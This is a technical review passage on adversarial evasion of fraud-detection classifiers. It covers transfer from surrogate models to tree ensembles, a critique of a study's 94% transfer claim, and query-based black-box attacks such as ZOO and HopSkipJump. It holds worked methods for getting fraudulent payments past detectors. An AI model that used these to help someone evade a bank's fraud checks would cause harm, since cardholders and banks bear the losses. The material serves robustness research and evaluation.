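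To test their account, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on another 5,900, tested on 1,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. The surrogates were trained on the images' own labels, so the attacker never queried the target. The models included logistic regression, three other linear and nonlinear methods, and small neural networks, each in strongly and weakly regularised versions. Random forests were used only as targets.

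For every kind of model, the more regularised version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. The more regularised surrogates also produced examples that transferred better (p < 0.05 in each comparison). Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images, about 1,200, did almost as well. The alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated with how much of the white-box attack's effect carried over to the target.

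These attacks pushed each image as far past the surrogate's boundary as the budget allowed. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate is wrong makes a smaller change, but leaves no margin for differences between the models. In fraud detection, one such difference is the threshold. It made standard attack software stop too early in Cartella and colleagues' tests.

### How a shift carries a row across a tree's split

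The formula above needs the target's gradient, so it doesn't apply to a decision tree. In a geometric example, the surrogate has the logit x₁ − x₂ − 1 and a probability threshold of 0.5, so it flags every row with a positive logit. With ε = 0.5, FGSM shifts each fraud by (−0.5, +0.5) and lowers its logit by 1. The target is a single-test tree that flags a row if x₁ > 1.

With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the surrogate's boundary is diagonal and the tree's is vertical. The shift moves every row up and to the left, perpendicular to the surrogate's boundary. It fools the surrogate if the row's logit was at most 1 before the shift, and it fools the tree if x₁ was at most 1.5.

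| Original row | Altered row | Surrogate's logit | Tree's decision | Votes in a forest of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 → −0.4 | flag → pass | 2 → 0 |
| (1.8, −0.1) | (1.3, 0.4) | 0.9 → −0.1 | flag → flag | 3 → 1 |
| (1.4, −1.2) | (0.9, −0.7) | 1.6 → 0.6 | flag → pass | 2 → 1 |

The row (1.4, −0.2) fools both models. The row (1.8, −0.1) fools only the surrogate, since the tree still flags it with x₁ at 1.3 after the shift. With ε = 1, it would move to (0.8, 0.9) and fool both. The row (1.4, −1.2) fools the tree but not the surrogate, so a transfer rate computed only over rows that fooled the surrogate would leave it out.

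The direction of the tree's test also matters. A tree that flagged small values of x₁, as a detector might to catch thieves' test purchases, would still flag all three rows after the shift if it had flagged them before.

In the last column of the table, the target becomes a forest with two more trees, one that flags x₂ < 0.2 and one that flags x₁ > 1.5. The shift moves the row (1.8, −0.1) across the tests in both added trees, so it now passes by majority vote, although the original tree still flags it. In a larger forest, the trees test the same feature at different values, and the share of votes to flag a row falls by the share of trees with a decisive test between the feature's old and new values. The decision threshold also matters, because a forest that flagged any row with at least 30% of the votes would still flag the rows left with one vote in three.

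Demontis and colleagues found that forests can be easy or hard targets. On the handwritten digits, small changes made using most surrogates fooled the forests. The researchers found one tree that classified an image by whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The training software picks thresholds from values in the data, so the threshold for a pixel that is nearly always blank in one class can be very close to zero.

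The same kinds of forest were much more robust on Android malware. The data described each app by the presence or absence of permissions, web addresses and other items. The attacker could add at most 30 of the 5,000 items in the model and remove none, since removing one might break the malware. The attack on the digits changed nearly every pixel, so it was likely to change the result of at least one test on every path through a tree. Thirty added items rarely affected enough trees to change the forest's vote. A thief who controls only a few features of a payment is more like the malware attacker.

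### When the surrogate's training differs from the bank's

In these experiments, the surrogate and target models were trained on separate samples of the same dataset. A fraudster's surrogate would rarely match the target so closely. Alecci and colleagues examined three kinds of mismatch: the source of the data, the model's architecture and the balance between the classes. They combined these into eight cases, from a perfect match to a mismatch in all three.

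They used photographs for three classification tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one dataset through Google and another through Bing, made four versions of each with class balances from 50/50 to 20/80, and trained three neural network architectures on every version. Each of the 72 models served as both a surrogate and a target for the other models in its task. They ran almost 13,000 tests, using seven attacks that relied on a surrogate and six simple image edits, such as blurring.

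Architecture made the clearest difference. All seven attacks worked better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, and often nearly failed when they didn't, even though all three architectures were neural networks for images. But a shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. Wang and colleagues found weak transfer between image models of the same architecture when only one had been trained to resist attacks.

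Class balance affected how well attacks transferred. When the target had been trained on a 20/80 mix, attacks that disguised the rarer class as the common one worked with every surrogate, while the reverse was very hard. Fraudsters always disguise the rare class, and fraud makes up far less than 20% of payments. A bank's low decision threshold would offset some of this advantage, because the detector would flag payments as fraud more readily.

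The evidence on how the source of the training data affects transfer is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the other direction, and found different success rates. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison doesn't show how much a mismatch lowers the success rate.

Djilani and colleagues provide a more direct measure, on tables. They used tabular foundation models, neural networks that their makers train in advance on synthetic tables. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to be classified, and the model needs no further training. When surrogate and target are the same foundation model, only the context can differ. In the following table, the target is the model TabPFNv2, and the figures are its recall after the attack:

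| Context of the surrogate | Loans | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | 70.5% |
| A tenth of the target's context | 46.0% | 36.9% |
| A full-size sample from the same dataset | 32.6% | 35.4% |
| The target's exact context | 9.2% | 30.8% |

On the loan data, an attacker with the right model and equally good data, but different rows, did less than 60% of the possible damage. These results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of ten points for the full-size sample. On the patient records, a tenth of the rows worked nearly as well as all of them.

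Alecci and colleagues also dispute the advice to use simple surrogates. They found that no architecture was always the best surrogate, which they see as contradicting Demontis and colleagues. But the two findings can both be true, because Alecci and colleagues measured simplicity by counting parameters across different architectures, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared models trained with the same algorithm but different amounts of regularisation.

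Their results also differed by task. Attacks transferred poorly for bicycles and motorbikes, which the models told apart almost perfectly, and well for men and women, where the models made more errors. Alecci and colleagues suggest that weaker models are easier targets. Part of the difference may come from how they counted successes. They attacked only images that "the model" had classified correctly, apparently meaning the surrogate. If so, images that the target misclassified even without an attack counted as successes.

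### Neural surrogates against forests and boosted trees

The most direct evidence on transfer from neural networks to tree models in tables comes from Djilani and colleagues. They attacked five neural networks designed for tabular data with CAPGD followed by a search method. They then gave the altered rows to a random forest and to XGBoost. The figures are the tree models' recall, in per cent:

| Source of the altered rows | Loans: forest | Loans: XGBoost | Web addresses: forest | Web addresses: XGBoost | Patients: forest | Patients: XGBoost |
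|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 49.3 | 80.4 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 42.6 | 66.5 |
| RLN | 7.8 | 11.8 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 70.7 |
| TabTransformer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 79.9 | 46.6 | 39.6 | 60.8 |
| TabNet | 28.1 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 67.4 |
| STG | 55.4 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 47.2 | 73.2 |
| Direct attack on the target | 27.5 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 |

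On the loan data, examples made against VIME cut the forest's recall to 6.5%, far lower than the direct attack did. The gradient half of the attack doesn't work on a forest, so the direct attack could use only the search method, which tries many candidate rows. A good surrogate can therefore be more useful to an attacker than full access to the target when the target has no gradients.

The choice of surrogate made a large difference, and no network was always the best. TabNet was the weakest surrogate against the forest on web addresses and by far the strongest on the patient records. An attacker who cannot test against the target has no obvious way to choose one. STG did badly on the loans because over half of the altered rows had not fooled even STG itself, which had a recall of 52.6% after the attack.

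Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. On the patient records, examples made against the forest lowered the recall of four of the five neural networks by less than one percentage point. One likely reason is that the search method is also designed to keep changes small. A small change can move a row across a threshold where the forest's score jumps, but it barely changes the score of a smoother model.

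The attacks did the most damage to the loan models, which were poor classifiers to begin with, and less to the much more accurate web-address models. This fits the suggestion that weaker models are easier targets, although three datasets are too few to establish it. The tests also favored the attacker, because the surrogates and targets were trained on the same data. None of the datasets contained card payments.

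*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in network security. The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network to recognise twelve types of network traffic, then altered the traffic records with FGSM against the neural network. At an ε of 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%. The neural network still classified 95.5% of the records correctly, even though the attack was computed on it.

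Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's collapse to the sharp thresholds in its trees. But the attack fooled the surrogate on fewer than one record in twenty, so most of the records that fooled the forest had not fooled the surrogate. The forest may have been sensitive to any small change. Its inputs included a timestamp and an identifier for each connection, and a tree can use very fine splits on these to pick out recorded attacks.

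### Transfer or general damage

A large enough change to the input makes any model err, even a change made without a surrogate. Alecci and colleagues found that simple edits made without any model beat the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task. Most of these cases involved surrogates and targets with different architectures. Wang and colleagues argue that the budget commonly used in image research, 16 brightness steps out of 255, is so large that successes may result from damage to the picture, and they prefer four steps.

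Another of their checks is whether the second model gives a specific wrong answer, which general damage to the input is unlikely to produce. This check doesn't help with a fraud detector, because it has only two classes and "legitimate" is the only wrong answer for a fraud.

A comparison with random changes works for any number of classes and is most important for tree models. Suppose both features of the row (1.4, −0.2) from the example above move by 0.5, each up or down at random. The surrogate passes the row only if x₁ falls and x₂ rises, which happens one time in four. The tree passes it whenever x₁ falls, which happens one time in two. A researcher who tested many such rows would see a transfer rate of 100%, but random changes of the same size would fool the tree 50% of the time.

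*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compares transferred attacks with random noise on XGBoost and two foundation models, using two datasets of network traffic. For each target, the researchers trained a small neural network to reproduce the target's scores, and it agreed with the target's decisions on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. They ran a form of PGD on this surrogate and gave the altered rows to the target, counting only rows that the target had classified correctly before the attack. They attribute the gap between the attack's success rate and that of random noise to the attack's direction.

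The attack's direction clearly mattered against XGBoost, even though the researchers computed the attack entirely on a neural network. The attack changed more of XGBoost's decisions than noise did, by up to 38.5 percentage points on one dataset, at an ε of 0.3 standard deviations, and 52 points on the other, at an ε of 0.1. A larger ε didn't always widen this gap. On the second dataset, at an ε of 0.5, the attack changed 64.7% of decisions but noise alone changed 26.1%, so the gap shrank to 38.6 points.

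The raw success rate can be misleading for the foundation models. For TabPFN-2.5, the gap between the attack's success rate and that of noise peaked at 38 points on one dataset and 54 on the other. For TabICL, the gap on the first dataset fell from 35 points at an ε of 0.05 to 0.6 points at 0.5, where noise fooled the model almost as often as the attack did. On the second dataset, it grew from 0.1 points to 51 over the same range.

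These gaps probably overstate what a fraudster without access to the detector could achieve. The surrogates learned from the target's own scores, which requires many queries, and the attack could change every feature freely. The noise was also weaker than the attack. Its changes were spread evenly between −ε and +ε, so they averaged only half of ε in size, while PGD tends to push features towards the limit. For the row (1.4, −0.2), this noise gets past the tree one time in ten, compared with one in two if every change has size ε.

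## The test of transfer from logistic regression to a random forest

Most of the evidence on transfer to tree models comes from loans, web addresses, network traffic and handwritten digits. Fok and colleagues tested transfer on card payments in *Foe for Fraud*. They altered fraudulent payments to get them past a logistic regression, gave the successful ones to a random forest, and found that 34 of 36 also got past the forest. They conclude from this 94% transfer rate that adversarial attacks are a systemic risk to fraud detection, and that using several kinds of model does not remove the risk. The test was small and some of the published figures are inconsistent, so the results support only a weaker conclusion.

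### The experiment

Fok and colleagues split the Kaggle/ULB dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Because frauds are rare, they added artificial ones with SMOTE. They then applied FGSM at ε = 2.2 to the test frauds that the logistic regression had flagged, using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
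|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unaltered | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression, frauds altered | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, unaltered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The random forest was trained on the same dataset, but the attack's calculations did not use the forest. Of the 36 altered frauds that got past the regression, 34 also got past the forest. Fok and colleagues do not report how the forest scored the altered frauds that the regression still caught.

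### What SMOTE does to the training data

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced the synthetic minority over-sampling technique in *SMOTE*. The algorithm takes a real fraud x and finds the k other frauds most similar to it. It picks one of these neighbours, x′, at random and creates a new row:

x_new = x + u·(x′ − x)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, so the new row lies on the line between two real frauds. If one fraud has an amount of 20 and a V14 of −3, and its neighbour has 60 and −5, then u = 0.25 gives a synthetic fraud with an amount of 30 and a V14 of −3.5.

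Four-fifths of the dataset contains about 394 frauds and 227,000 genuine payments. Fok and colleagues do not say how many synthetic frauds they added. If they made the two classes equal in size, which is the usual setting, SMOTE created more than 570 synthetic frauds for each real one.

A model trained on balanced data gives scores as if half of all payments were fraudulent. In a logistic regression, balancing the data adds roughly ln(577), or 6.4, to every logit. A threshold of 0.5 then flags about the same payments as a threshold of 0.002 would on a model trained at the true fraud rate. This helps explain the regression's low precision, which implies roughly 450 false alarms.

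SMOTE also depends on the scale of the columns, because it measures similarity by distance. Fok and colleagues print an example row with unscaled columns. The time column has a standard deviation of 47,488 seconds, according to a notebook on the code-sharing site Jovian, while no anonymised feature has one above 2. If SMOTE ran on the unscaled columns, it chose neighbours almost entirely by when the frauds took place, and many synthetic frauds lie between real ones that have little in common except their timing.

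A more common problem is leakage, which occurs when researchers apply SMOTE before splitting the data. A synthetic fraud in the training set may then lie between two real ones, one of which is in the test set, so the model trains on a row very close to a test case. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the technique, cites an analysis of more than 20 studies on predicting premature births, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the data were split first. Of the 71 papers on SMOTE methods in the review, 36 do not say whether the resampling was confined to the training data. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) calls balancing before splitting the most common fault in research on card fraud, and *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that a researcher named Kabane reproduced the resulting inflated scores on the Kaggle/ULB data.

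The test set Fok and colleagues used for their forest contains no synthetic frauds, although they mention SMOTE before they mention the split and the forest's scores are almost perfect. The test set has 56,962 rows, a fifth of the original dataset. If they had balanced the whole dataset before splitting it, a fifth of it would have had about 113,700 rows, half of them frauds.

The published figures do not show whether SMOTE used test frauds to create synthetic training rows. If it did, the forest's recall of 0.95 is too high, and the forest may have learned narrow regions around the test frauds. A large shift would easily move a row out of such a region.

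### The counts behind the 94%

The forest's confusion matrix does not match its stated scores. The matrix shows 96 frauds flagged, none missed and five false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00. Fok and colleagues state a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95. The scores would match if the matrix was printed with its rows and columns swapped, in which case the forest missed five frauds and raised no false alarms.

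The swap also changes the number of frauds in the test set, from 96 to 101. Neither number fits the stratified split that Fok and colleagues describe, which keeps the share of frauds equal in both parts and would put 98 in the test set. The logistic regression's results offer a way to check. It flagged 92% of the frauds before the attack, and 36 of them then got past it. The table below, calculated from these two figures, gives the recall after the attack for each possible number of frauds:

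| Frauds in the test set | Flagged before | Flagged after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (matrix as printed) | 88 | 52 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 98 (stratified split) | 90 | 54 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 101 (matrix swapped) | 93 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

Only a total of 101 frauds in the test set gives the published recall of 0.56. A total of 98 would be off by just one payment, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the swapped matrix. A purely random split could easily put 101 frauds in the test set, since the number would vary by about nine either way.

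The 94% is a share of the 36 frauds that had already evaded the regression. Fok and colleagues give no margin of error, but the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of 82% to 98%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the frauds as independent, and several may come from the same stolen card.

The interval also doesn't cover other attacks. On a logistic regression, FGSM moves every fraud by the same vector, so the test applied a single shift to all 36 rows. In a regression trained on other payments, some weights could have different signs, and the resulting shift might transfer better or worse.

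Fok and colleagues attacked about 90 frauds, and 34 of them (38%, or 37% if they attacked 93) got past both models. This percentage isn't the forest's miss rate under attack, because nobody tested the forest on the 54 to 57 altered frauds that the regression caught, and it might have missed some of them.

The forest would have missed few of the 34 frauds without the alteration. If the matrix is swapped, the forest missed five frauds before the attack, so the alteration caused at least 29 of the misses. If the matrix is correct as printed, the alteration caused all 34.

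### How large a shift of 2.2 is

Fok and colleagues describe the changes as subtle. They show one fraudulent transaction before and after the attack, which moved each of its 30 features by 2.2. The table below compares some of these changes with the spread of each feature. The spreads for V1 to V28 come from the notebook *a02 fraud statistics*, and the spread for the amount comes from the notebook on Jovian. The shifts in standard deviations are calculated from these figures.

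| Feature | Before | After | Middle half of all payments | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V17 | −7.14 | −4.94 | −0.48 to 0.40 | 2.6 |
| V14 | −3.46 | −1.26 | −0.43 to 0.49 | 2.3 |
| V12 | −3.53 | −1.33 | −0.41 to 0.62 | 2.2 |
| V10 | −2.50 | −0.30 | −0.54 to 0.45 | 2.0 |
| V11 | 2.56 | 0.36 | −0.76 to 0.74 | 2.2 |
| V16 | −2.47 | −0.27 | −0.47 to 0.52 | 2.5 |
| V1 | −2.14 | −4.34 | −0.92 to 1.32 | 1.1 |
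| V28 | −0.15 | −2.35 | −0.05 to 0.08 | 6.7 |
| Amount | 19.73 | 17.53 | 5.60 to 77.17 | 0.009 |

The amount and the time shift only slightly, but every anonymised feature shifts by at least 1.1 standard deviations. V28 shifts by about 17 times its interquartile range across all payments.

The anonymised features are principal components and therefore uncorrelated, so the total shift is the square root of the sum of their squared shifts. Measured in standard deviations, this is 15.6. The root-mean-square distance of a payment from the centre of the dataset, in the same units, is 5.3. The attack therefore moves a fraud about three times as far as a typical payment lies from the average one, which is too far to call "subtle".

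FGSM moved all the features by the same number, 2.2, and the transaction amount seems untouched only because 2.2 is tiny on its scale. The small changes in time and amount therefore don't support Fok and colleagues' further inference that the attack targets abstract features instead of the raw details of a payment.

Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on the same dataset with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations and changed no decisions. Fok and colleagues' shift is 11 to 67 times as large, depending on the anonymised feature.

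### Why the altered frauds got past the forest

Fok and colleagues suggest three reasons for the high transfer rate but did not test them. FGSM may disturb features that the forest relies on. The two models may have learned similar decision boundaries because they were trained on the same dataset. Finally, the forest's random sampling of rows and features may not protect it against a systematic shift in the input distribution.

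The printed fraud fits the idea that the attack disturbed important features. *a02 fraud statistics* ranks the anonymised features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about whether a payment is fraudulent. The top six are V17, V14, V12, V10, V11 and V16. In the printed fraud, all six moved towards zero, which is their average over all payments, and three of them ended up within the middle half. A tree that flags payments with a V10 below −2, for example, would have flagged this fraud before the attack and passed it afterwards. (Fok and colleagues write that the attack may shift the forest's decision boundary for such features. The forest itself doesn't change, so what moves is the payment.)

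Researchers could test this explanation by shifting only those six features. If the forest still classified most of the frauds as legitimate, the large shifts in the other features, such as V28, would be unnecessary.

The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the two models have similar boundaries. The regression raised roughly 450 false alarms on the test set and the forest raised five at most, so they disagree about hundreds of genuine payments, nearly all of which only the regression flagged. A fraud that gets past a model that flags many payments will often get past one that flags few, even if their boundaries have different shapes. Part of the 94% may reflect this difference in strictness.

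That can't be the whole explanation if the test set had 101 frauds, because the forest would then also have caught at least three that the regression missed. A fairer comparison would raise the regression's threshold until it produced as few false alarms as the forest. More altered frauds would then get past the regression, and the share of them that also got past the forest could fall.

If the forest failed because the attack altered the distribution of the inputs, random changes of the same size might have worked nearly as well. Fok and colleagues report no test with random noise, so the effect of the attack's direction can't be separated from that of its size. They cite *Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Agarwal and Ratha, 2021), which altered card-fraud data with mathematical operations that did not depend on any classifier. A comparison with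 changes of that kind would have been useful here.

The missing test would simply move each feature of the same 36 frauds up or down by 2.2 at random and give the resulting rows to the forest. The outcome is hard to predict because random shifts would often make V14 or V17 look even more fraudulent, but would also move the frauds far from those the forest had learned to recognise.

### Why recall stops falling at 0.56

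Fok and colleagues also varied ε. The regression's recall fell steadily until ε reached 2.2 and then stayed at 0.56. A logistic regression can't behave this way if the software computes the attack correctly and does not clip the altered rows. As the derivation for FGSM showed, every increase in ε lowers every fraud's logit further, so recall must eventually reach zero. Fok and colleagues conclude from the plateau that FGSM has a maximum effectiveness, which would reassure banks because over half of all frauds would be safe from the attack however large the changes.

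They offer two explanations for the plateau. One is that large changes make the frauds unrealistic and perhaps easier for an anomaly detector to catch. But the regression has no anomaly detector, and it gives a row with a lower logit a lower score even if the row is unrealistic. The other is that large changes move frauds so far beyond the decision boundary that further changes don't matter. That is true of the frauds that have already got past the model, but it doesn't explain why the model still catches the rest.

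A possible cause is that rounding turned the gradients of the frauds with the highest logits into zeros, so FGSM left those frauds unchanged. This happens above a logit of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit. Logits that large are plausible here because SMOTE probably added about 6 to every logit, and unscaled columns can produce large logits. The changes in the printed row also differ from 2.2 in about the seventh decimal place (V1 moved by −2.19999974, for example), which is typical of 32-bit arithmetic. But that shows only how the software stored the altered rows, and it may have computed the gradients more precisely.

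Clipping would also produce a plateau, but it had not affected the printed fraud, whose features all moved by the full 2.2. A short plateau could also appear if no frauds had logits in the relevant range, in which case recall would fall again at a higher ε.

Anyone with the trained model could find out which explanation is right:

- Compare the frauds that the regression still caught with their originals. If saturation is the cause, the rows are identical.
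- Replace the gradient of the loss with the weight vector, which never becomes zero. If saturation is the cause, the plateau disappears.
- Add up the absolute values of the weights. At a threshold of 0.5, saturation can explain a plateau that begins at 2.2 only if this sum is at most 37/2.2, or about 17. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is 17/2.2, or about 8.

If the gradients saturated, Fok and colleagues understated the damage to the regression at larger values of ε. They would also have measured the transfer rate on an unusual group of frauds. The 36 that evaded the regression would be those with lower scores, because the attack would never have altered the 57 or so with the highest scores. Frauds that the regression scores as extreme probably get extreme scores from the forest as well, so they might have transferred less often.

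### Follow-up work and a better test

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply to it. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present both the 94% and the plateau as findings but add no new data. Two of them also worked on *Foe for Fraud*. The survey also describes a study of high-frequency trading models in which one kind of network looked resistant to direct attacks because its gradients were uninformative, but was highly vulnerable to transferred attacks. It doesn't discuss whether a similar problem might explain the plateau. *FraudBench* includes the same card data and a tree model, but it attacks the tree model directly and doesn't test transfer from a surrogate.

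The closest later test, in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), concerns malware. FGSM examples made against a neural network got past a random forest 18.9% of the time at a budget (ε) of 0.01 and 38.9% at 0.075. PGD did worse at every budget, with rates of 16.0% and 32.5% at those two. The paper attributes this to repeated steps fitting the attack too closely to the surrogate. The data, budgets and surrogates differ too much from those of Fok and colleagues to read anything into the similarity between the 38.9% rate and the 38% of attacked frauds that fooled both of their models.

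Some of Fok and colleagues' results are still valid despite these problems. The attack made the logistic regression miss over a third of the frauds it had previously caught. At least 29 altered frauds also got past a random forest that had flagged them before they were altered, although the attack was computed without the forest. This shows that a forest trained on card data can miss frauds altered to evade a much simpler model.

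The results don't establish how often attacks transfer between models. Fok and colleagues tested one surrogate and one target, both trained on the same dataset, whereas a fraudster would rarely have the bank's data. The features are anonymised, so we can't tell whether a real payment could produce any of the altered rows. A test on a single forest is too little to support the claim that transferability can expose all of a bank's models.

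A better experiment could use the same public data:

1. Split the data before applying SMOTE, and train the surrogate and the target on separate payments. Rotate the test set so that all 492 frauds are attacked once.
2. Standardise the columns, and test values of ε from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations. Use the gradient of the logit, and check the regression's recall against the value that the formula predicts.
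3. Train at least 20 surrogates on different samples of payments, and attack both random forests and boosted trees. Set all thresholds to produce the same share of false alarms.
4. Give the target every altered fraud, including those that the surrogate still catches. Alongside them, test the same frauds with random shifts of equal size.
5. Publish the counts for each combination of surrogate and target decisions, before and after the attack.

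If both models flagged 90% of the frauds before the attack, the transfer rate would be based on about 440 cases instead of 36, and its margin of error would be at most five percentage points. The gap between the attack and the random shifts at an ε of 0.5 or less would be the most informative result. A wide gap would show that the direction computed on a logistic regression transfers to trees. If the gap appeared only at an ε of 2, or not at all, the 94% would mainly reflect the size of the changes. A second run on Sparkov, whose columns have readable names, could test whether the attack still works when it changes only what a thief controls.

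## Black-box attacks that learn from the detector's responses

An attacker who can submit payments to a detector and see its responses doesn't need a surrogate. Each submission is a query, and the attacker uses the responses so far to choose the next one. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that such an attack loses nothing in transfer because it works on the target model itself. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes hybrid attacks, in which the attacker builds an example on a surrogate and then refines it with queries.

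In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's score for every row submitted, while in a decision-based attack they see only whether the model accepts or declines the row. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, consider the decision-based setting the most practical. A thief at an online checkout sees at most whether the payment goes through, so score-based attacks are mainly useful to a bank testing its own detector.

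### Attacks that use the score

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates a model's gradient from its scores. To get the slope for one feature, the attacker submits the row twice, once with that feature raised by a small step h and once with it lowered by h. If f is a loss computed from the score, and e_i changes only feature i, then

slope ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per feature, or 60 for the 30 features of the Kaggle/ULB data. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues update a small batch of pixel values at a time. The estimates can be rough, because attacks such as FGSM need only the sign of each gradient component.

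In principle, the method also works on models that aren't neural networks, but on a tree model h has to be large enough to change the result of a test. The three boosted trees from the first section, with leaf values of −1.1, −0.6 and +0.3, give the €480 payment a score of 0.20. Suppose the third tree gives +0.3 if the amount exceeds €450 and −0.6 otherwise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used an h of 0.0001, which is 2.5 cents on a standardised amount with a standard deviation of €250. Both queries then reach the same leaves and return the same score, so the estimated slope is zero. With an h of €50, the queries at €530 and €430 return scores of 0.20 and 0.09. The attacker learns that a lower amount helps, and the second query's score is already below a threshold of 0.10.

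*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It picks a random square of neighbouring pixels, changes them, and keeps the change if the loss improves. As *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains, every step uses the whole perturbation budget, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Neighbouring columns in a payment table have no special relation to each other, so a version for tables would change a random group of features instead. The large changes suit tree models because each one is likely to push feature values across some of the trees' split thresholds.

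On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. It sometimes did better than white-box attacks, partly because it doesn't fail when gradients vanish. Even if a fraud's logit is so high that FGSM can't move it, a random shift with a large ε can lower the logit enough to change the score visibly, and the search can continue from there. A bank could use Square Attack to check a detector that seems to resist gradient attacks.

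### Attacks that use only the decision

Most small changes to a flagged payment leave it flagged, so an attacker who sees only the detector's decisions learns little from making them. Decision-based attacks therefore start from a payment that already passes and move it towards the fraudulent one.

In Boundary Attack, the earlier of the two main methods, each step proposes a random move that brings the passing row closer to the original fraud. If the new row still passes, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and has wasted a query. HopSkipJump also makes use of the rows that fail. It repeats three steps:

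1. Search the line between the passing row and the fraud by repeated halving, until the row is only just on the passing side of the decision boundary.
2. Submit about 100 rows, each a tiny random shift away from that point. Average the shifts, counting those that pass as positive and those that the model flags as negative. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the region that passes.
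3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the row passes. Then go back to step 1.

The single-test tree from the section on transfer, which flags a row if x₁ > 1, shows why this works without a gradient. The fraud is at (1.4, −0.2), and the attacker starts from a genuine payment at (0.2, 0.6). The line between them meets the boundary at (1, 0.07). A small shift from that point passes if it lowers x₁ and fails if it raises x₁, whatever it does to x₂. On average, the x₂ parts cancel out, leaving a direction that only lowers x₁. A step of 0.48 in that direction takes the row to (0.52, 0.07), and the line from there to the fraud meets the boundary at (1, −0.08). Further rounds bring the attacker closer to (1, −0.2), the passing row nearest the fraud.

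The boundary of a tree model consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. The estimate is good on a face but less reliable near an edge where two faces meet. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that their method converges for smooth models, so the proof doesn't cover trees.

HopSkipJump is much more efficient than Boundary Attack. After 1,000 queries on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, its typical altered image was at a distance of 0.56 from the original, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack. It still needs many queries, even on data with few features, because it uses 100 random shifts in the first round and increases that number with the square root of the round number. Ten rounds therefore take about 2,250 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright allowed up to 25,000 queries per image.

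### Cartella and colleagues' tests

Cartella and colleagues at Sony tested ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on XGBoost, a tree model. They trained it on part of the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 risky applications as frauds. They chose a decision threshold of 0.192 using a measure that favours recall over precision. The model flagged 82 of the risky applications in the test set, a recall of 91%, with a precision of 42.5%.

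The standard versions of the three attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox got none of the 82 applications accepted. Once the researchers gave the software the true threshold, all three succeeded on all 82.

The failure came from the software's default threshold of 0.5. On the validation data, the model's recall was 38% at that threshold and 95% at 0.192, so about 60% of the risky applications it flagged at 0.192 scored below 0.5. The software would have treated these as already accepted and left them unchanged. ZOO also needed a new loss, because the original one reaches its minimum at a score of 0.5. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with the amount by which the score exceeds the model's true threshold.

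The 0% shouldn't reassure a bank. An attacker who queries a live detector doesn't need to know the true threshold, because the decisions they receive already depend on it.

The 100% success rate is also unsurprising, because Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from a row that the model accepts, and the researchers set no limit on how far the final row could be from the original. A more informative result is that all three attacks still succeeded on every application when they could not change four of the 20 features, including age and credit history, and had to use permitted values in the rest. Without the restriction to permitted values, 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible. In one case, ZOO lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account.

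Cartella and colleagues also adjusted how the attacks measure distance, so that changes to fields staff are likely to check counted for more. The number of such fields that Boundary Attack altered then fell from 592 to 214. HopSkipJump improved much less, from 554 to 465. They mention similar results on the IEEE-CIS payment data but omit the details for lack of space.

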